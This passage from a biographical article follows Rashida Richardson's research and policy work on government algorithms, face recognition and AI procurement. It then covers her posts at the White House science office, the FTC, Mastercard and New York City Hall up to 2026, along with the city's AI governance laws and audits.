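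*Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*, Richardson and Kak's summary of the article, compares gang databases with systems in other countries, including Indian police files on "habitual offenders" and Universal Credit, the British welfare system. The comparison shows how an official label can follow a person from one agency to another. It is less useful for writing a law, because a welfare system has to keep records on everyone it pays, while a police force can decide not to keep a gang list.

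At the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in June 2021, the paper won the Reidenberg-Kerr Award for the best paper by scholars without tenure.

### Segregation as a cause

Better database rules would not remove the inequalities recorded in the data. In *Racial Segregation and The Data-Driven Society*, Richardson (2021) argued that racial segregation plays a central role in the inequalities that data-driven technologies reproduce and amplify. In her account, segregation affects how people build and use these technologies, and limits what they recognize as algorithmic bias and which remedies they consider. The *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published the essay in 2022.

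Boston's school assignment program, which Richardson described in her article on definitions, shows how this can happen. The city's public schools adopted the program in 2014, partly to address decades of segregation. It used children's home addresses to offer them a choice of schools closer to home. But where Black and white families live in different neighborhoods, assigning children by address can separate them by race, even if the program doesn't use race as a factor. A 2018 evaluation found that the program had intensified segregation across the city's schools. More accurate calculations would not have solved this, because the neighborhoods were already segregated.

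Boston found the problem only because the school system commissioned an evaluation, a step Richardson noted that most governments do not take. The case supports her claim about programs that rely on location, but one city is not enough to show that segregation is central to the failures of data-driven technology in general. Some of the other failures she describes have more immediate causes. Her account of the Idaho spreadsheet, for example, does not involve race.

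*Racializing Algorithms*, an article by the law professor Jessica Eaglin, makes a more radical objection that applies to the remedies Richardson and many other scholars have proposed. It argues that both improving the algorithms used in criminal justice and abolishing them through law can legitimize the way race structures society. Eaglin was not writing about Richardson, and the two agree that technical fixes leave deeper causes in place. But Richardson still thought legal limits were worth having, and she spent much of the same year working out what they should be.

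### Proposals for governments

Richardson's first paper for the German Marshall Fund, *Addressing the Harmful Effects of Predictive Analytics Technologies* (November 2020), concerned software that learns from past data to forecast what people will do. Police departments used such software, housing agencies used it to decide which homeless people should get help first, and child welfare agencies used it to estimate which parents might mistreat a child. Richardson recommended a moratorium on its use in government. During that time, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would study its effects, in consultation with communities where agencies had used it. She also wanted annual public disclosure of any such technology that agencies bought or used with federal money, and a risk assessment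 of each system that took account of public comment.

The moratorium is the hardest of these proposals to defend in full. Richardson acknowledged in her article on definitions that decades of research suggest statistical models outperform human experts at many kinds of forecasting. Suspending all such models could leave some decisions to people who make more mistakes. She answered that accuracy is only part of the question, because the comparison leaves out existing inequality and officials' discretion in using forecasts. That is a good reason to suspend a program that scores parents on biased records, but a weaker reason to suspend every forecast a government makes about groups of people.

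In *Facial Recognition in the Public Sector* (2021), Richardson surveyed the laws on face recognition in several countries. She made few recommendations beyond urging policymakers to learn from other jurisdictions, but her comparisons showed gaps in existing bans. San Francisco, which in 2019 became the first place to ban city agencies from using the technology, still let them receive its results inadvertently. A company that ran face recognition on home doorbell cameras could therefore share information with the police without breaking the law. Boston tried to close that gap in 2020 by also barring officials from obtaining the analysis through someone else.

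Utah regulated the technology instead of banning it. Before running a search, police had to name a specific crime and set out facts linking the suspect to it. The state's Department of Public Safety also had to report each year on the types of crime involved and the number of likely matches.

*Facial Recognition Technology*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, opposed bans. It cited a 2021 NIST report that found large gains in accuracy and fewer racial and gender errors in the more accurate systems. Those gains weaken the argument that the technology should be banned because it misidentifies people. They do not address Richardson's concerns about mugshot databases, which keep photographs of people who were never convicted, or about police following people through public places, which a more accurate system would make more effective.

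Her most practical paper was *Best Practices for Government Procurement of Data-Driven Technologies* (Richardson, 2021), which agencies could follow without new legislation. The shadow report had covered what agencies should refuse in a contract, and this paper added questions for purchasing officials to ask before they signed one. The first was what problem the technology would solve, since an agency may want a product only because a salesperson has pitched it. Officials should also find out whether the agency already owns something similar, and write down the answers.

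The next step was to choose how to approach the market. An agency unsure whether a technology works can run a short pilot, and one that knows too little about the available products can ask vendors for information without promising to buy. Requesting price quotes makes sense only once the agency knows exactly what it needs.

Richardson then turned to the contract, advising officials to settle who owns the data and whether the vendor may use it for other business. They should ask whether the vendor will waive its rights when someone requests information under a public records law. If nobody has audited the product, the contract should give the agency the right to do so. It should also specify who is responsible if the product causes harm and what happens if another company buys the vendor.

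Officials are not required to ask the guide's questions, nor vendors to accept its terms, and an agency with only one possible supplier has little bargaining power. The Ford Foundation (2023), which had helped pay for the guide, listed it as a resource in its advice on spotting warning signs in companies that sell technology to governments.

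## White House, FTC, Mastercard and New York City Hall, 2021 to 2026

From July 2021 Richardson worked mainly for large institutions, whose official documents seldom name the staff who drafted them. Her part in these employers' work is therefore harder to trace than her part in the papers published under her name. Her own CV gives the fullest account of her duties, but it describes kinds of work and names few individual projects.

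### The White House science office

From July 2021 to February 2022, Richardson worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a White House office that advises the president. Her title was senior policy advisor for data and democracy. She joined the office's Technology Division, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

In an interview with Northeastern University about the appointment, she said that a civil rights practitioner "traditionally might not have been in this office". She saw the office's hires as a sign that the Biden administration was approaching technology "with a critical eye toward equity". Her subjects included AI, privacy, surveillance and how the government buys technology. She wrote legal analysis and policy proposals, advised the office's director, and helped with speeches and op-eds. She also planned and co-led meetings with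 other agencies and outside groups.

In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced that it would develop "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world". OSTP's *Listening to the American People* describes the year of consultation that followed. The office held six panel discussions on subjects from criminal justice to health care, each with an outside organization. Richardson had ties to two of these organizations, the German Marshall Fund and EPIC.

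Some of the panelists had been involved in cases she had worked on or written about. Kristian Lum, who had tested PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's drug arrests, spoke on the criminal justice panel. Fabian Rogers of the Atlantic Plaza Towers tenants' association spoke on the panel about jobs, schools and housing. Two of his neighbors had addressed the New York task force in 2019. Richardson may have helped choose them, since her CV mentions planning this kind of event. But both panelists were well known in the field by then, and other officials moderated all six panels.

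Several panelists wanted agencies to consult the people a system would affect before anyone built it. Various speakers on the criminal justice panel said transparency was important but would not make officials accountable by itself. Speakers on the jobs, schools and housing panel wanted people to be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead.

OSTP also issued a request for information on biometric technologies, which identify people, or infer things about them, from physical traits such as faces and voices. The office asked who was using them, where, and under what policies. Richardson had addressed some of the same questions in her survey of face recognition laws earlier that year. OSTP received 130 responses, including ones from the NYCLU, Palantir, the Innocence Project and the International Association of Chiefs of Police. About 300 people also took part in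 two listening sessions.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the resulting *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, eight months after Richardson left. It sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when a system is in use and get an explanation of its results, and be able to turn to a human instead.

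The 2019 shadow report had also called for explanations and checks on discrimination. This overlap is weak evidence of Richardson's influence, because many civil rights groups had been asking for the same things, and several of them met OSTP during the consultation. She did work at OSTP for roughly the first third of the process, on the subjects it covered.

The Blueprint was advisory and did not bind agencies or companies. It is now on the archived Biden White House website.

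In December 2021 the Immigrant Defense Project published a report by Richardson and Mizue Aizeki on digital identity cards in "smart city" projects, the only report on her CV from these months. Its subtitle linked the projects to inequality and surveillance.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In February 2022 Richardson moved to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, where she was attorney advisor to its chair, Lina Khan, until April 2023. She drafted and edited speeches, letters and policy statements for Khan and for the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, and looked for leads that could become investigations. She was also Khan's liaison with other agencies and gave technical help to Congress.

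#### The notice on commercial surveillance

In August 2022 the FTC began to consider rules on commercial surveillance, which it defined as "the business of collecting, analyzing, and profiting from information about people" (Federal Trade Commission, 2022). It started with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks the public questions before it decides whether to write a rule.

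The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) asked how common harmful practices were and whether the agency should regulate how companies collect, use, keep and sell consumer data. The first question had a legal purpose, because the FTC can propose such a rule only if it has reason to believe that a practice is prevalent.

A rule would also have let the FTC seek fines in more cases. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can seek a fine when a company knowingly breaks a specific rule. The notice's 95 questions covered such fines, children's data, targeted advertising and "algorithmic disgorgement", which means making a company delete algorithms it built with data it should not have had.

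#### Richardson's panel

The clearest public record of Richardson's work at the FTC is from an online forum held on September 8, 2022, about the notice. The Federal Trade Commission (2022) listed her in the agenda as moderator of a panel of consumer advocates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Participates in FTC Event on “Commercial Surveillance and Data Security”* summarized her questions.

She wanted to know how online tracking affected children, teenagers and groups protected by antidiscrimination law. She asked whether transparency helps, and whether it helps to require companies to collect only the data they need, a rule known as data minimization. She also asked about the limits of "notice and consent", the usual American approach, in which a company publishes a privacy policy and treats its users as having agreed to it.

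Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC answered that many people cannot understand harmful data collection or protect themselves from it unless regulators step in. Harlan Yu of Upturn and Spencer Overton of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies gave examples of discrimination in housing and employment. They urged the FTC to limit how data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, collect and combine sensitive data.

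The panelists strongly supported national standards, but two of them described uses of data that a strict rule could hinder. Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum mentioned research, public health and fraud detection. Overton said that targeting can bring messages about sickle cell disease to Black audiences. A housing advertiser could use the same information about race to keep its listings away from Black renters. A rule on collecting the data would affect both uses, while a rule on how companies use it could treat them differently.

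Richardson's questions about civil rights fit her earlier writing. But she was moderating for the FTC, and the Future of Privacy Forum took the questions as a sign of its interests rather than hers.

#### What became of the FTC's plans

Two of the five commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, had voted against the notice, and critics argued that Congress had never given the FTC power to write such broad rules. The FTC extended the deadline for public comments by a month, to November 2022. It had not proposed a rule when Khan's time as chair ended in January 2025.

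The FTC also opened an Office of Technology in February 2023, two months before Richardson left, to give its lawyers and investigators technical expertise. Her CV lists the "creation of new offices and roles within the agency" among the chair's projects she worked on, but it does not name the offices. She probably helped create this one, though that is unconfirmed.

She occasionally spoke in public during these months, including at the Second Circuit's judicial conference in June 2022 and an advertising industry event that October. In March 2022 the Legal Aid Society gave her its Magnus Mukoro Award for Integrity in Forensic Science.

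### Mastercard

Richardson was senior counsel for artificial intelligence at Mastercard from April 2023 to December 2025. The AI Summit New York, where she spoke, listed her title as senior counsel for privacy and data protection, artificial intelligence.

She was the lawyer for the company's AI products. When engineers and data scientists developed one, she reviewed it, explained which laws and regulations applied, and advised on how to reduce the risks. She also helped write and implement the company's internal AI policies.

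The job also included negotiating AI addendums, extra terms that companies attach to a main contract. Richardson had written about such terms from the customer's side in her 2021 guide for governments. A company's lawyer settles similar questions, such as who owns the data, but in the company's interest. Her CV does not give the terms she negotiated, so it is unclear how closely they matched her own advice.

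She also led Mastercard's AI policy strategy in what her CV calls "key global regions". She tracked new legislation, dealt with regulators, briefed policymakers and worked to increase the company's influence in trade associations. This put her on the other side of debates over regulation from the advocacy groups she had worked for, although a company does not necessarily oppose every rule they want. The CV does not list the positions she took for Mastercard.

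Richardson spoke on a German Marshall Fund panel on AI governance in June 2023, and TechCrunch interviewed her in February 2024 for *The Women in AI making a difference*.

### Universities and advisory boards

Richardson's leave from Northeastern ended while she was still at Mastercard. The university's Institute for Experiential AI lists her main appointment in political science and describes her as an adjunct professor and part-time lecturer at the law school.

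She is also a senior AI policy expert at the institute, in a group that advises companies on responsible AI, audits models and helps clients comply with regulations. In January 2025 she became Distinguished Scholar of Technology and Policy at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, a university in Massachusetts.

She joined several advisory boards while working for Mastercard:

- the Research Center for the Philosophy of Technology at the University of Milan, in October 2023
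- the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, part of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in April 2024
- the US board of the Eticas Foundation, based in Barcelona, in May 2024
- Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, in January 2025

She also remained an adviser to EPIC and to Foxglove, a London organization, keeping her connections with civil rights and privacy groups while she represented a company. Advisers' duties vary widely, so these positions are little indication of how much work she did for any of the groups.

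Organizations' biographies of Richardson from this period can be misleading. The Institute for Experiential AI and the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies still describe her as Mastercard's senior counsel.

### The New York City Mayor's Office

Richardson joined New York City's government in March 2026 as senior advisor for technology and innovation to Julia Kerson, the deputy mayor for operations under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. According to City & State, which found the appointment on her LinkedIn profile, her job is to connect Kerson with the Office of Technology and Innovation and the Mayor's Office of Operations.

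The Office of Technology and Innovation runs much of the city's technology. Its head, the computer scientist Lisa Gelobter, is also the city's chief technology officer. She started shortly before Richardson and reports to Kerson too. Under the previous mayor, Eric Adams, the chief technology officer eventually reported directly to him.

The job description did not specifically mention making AI policy. A source familiar with the position told City & State that Richardson would support Kerson and Gelobter on a range of subjects including AI. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* reported that she advises on AI. City Hall and the technology office refused the publication's requests to interview Richardson and Gelobter.

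Before Richardson had done much of the job, Andrew Rasiej, who founded the technology center Civic Hall, said her appointment showed that the administration wanted AI to serve equity and democratic participation as well as efficiency. He was expressing a hope as an outsider.

#### What the city already used

In January 2026, before Richardson arrived, Mamdani called the city's MyCity AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and promised to get rid of it, which he later did. The chatbot had given business owners illegal advice.

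The city uses many other systems. The child welfare agency has a tool that uses geographic and demographic data to help decide which cases to review. The 311 app, which residents use to report problems, can match a photograph to the right type of request. In the city's report for 2025, at least one agency and four mayoral offices said they used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails. The transportation department is expanding a trial of AI sensors that analyze street traffic.

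The public knows about many of these tools because agencies have had to report their algorithms every year since about 2020. The annual report is a considerable improvement on 2019, when officials would not give even their own task force a list, but agencies decide for themselves what to report.

#### The laws of 2025

In November 2025 the city council passed three bills that it called the GUARD Act. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who then chaired the technology committee, sponsored two of them. The New York City Council described what each would do:

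- **An oversight office.** An independent Office of Algorithmic Accountability would audit and monitor agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public.
- **Common standards.** Agencies would have to meet citywide requirements on fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
- **A public list.** The new office would publish every AI system that it had assessed before an agency put it into use.

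The council criticized the Adams administration's 2023 AI plan because agencies could choose whether to follow it. The new laws are closer to the shadow report's proposals but do not go as far. The public list covers only the systems the office has assessed, not every system in use, and the council's description does not mention a right to sue.

The city had until June 2026 to create the office. Its budget included $1.4 million for six employees, but in July City & State found no sign that the office existed. City Hall said over the summer that the work was moving ahead.

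#### The comptroller's audit

The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audits the city's agencies. In 2023 he found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI after examining a sample that included the police, the schools and the child welfare agency. In a follow-up published on August 27, 2026, he reported that the technology office had only partially carried out each of his three earlier recommendations, which were to adopt a common framework for AI, identify gaps in policy and put effective controls in place.

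Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported that the city had developed definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But some of the risk assessments were voluntary, and the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for complaints. According to Smart Cities Dive, the technology office also had not yet set requirements for approving tools or procedures for checking them for accuracy and bias.

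A spokesperson for the technology office replied that its latest annual report, in March, had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could reflect better reporting or more tools, and it does not address the comptroller's point that agencies report on themselves.

The audit assessed the city's progress as of April 2026, a month after Richardson started, so it mostly evaluates the work of earlier officials. The delay in opening the accountability office happened during her time at City Hall, but the administration is responsible for creating the office, and neither City Hall nor the press has said whether that work is part of her job.

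#### Decisions since the summer

As of July, Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, had not agreed to the full moratorium on AI tools in schools that parents' groups, teachers and most council members wanted. On September 2, the NYC Mayor's Office announced a moratorium on generative AI, which it called the broadest in the country (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026).

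Two weeks later, in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), New York City's elected watchdog, Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, called for more safeguards.

In October the city turned to companies' chatbots, with a new rule that would make businesses connect customers to a human quickly when a chatbot could not fulfill their requests (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). The rule resembles the Blueprint's principle that people should be able to reach a person, but this does not show that Richardson proposed it.

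No public source credits Richardson with any of these decisions. The most specific account of her work so far comes from Gutiérrez, who told City & State in July that she was encouraged by talks with Richardson and Gelobter. Gutiérrez thought the city was "in a better position" under the new administration and described Gelobter as "genuinely excited about guardrails".
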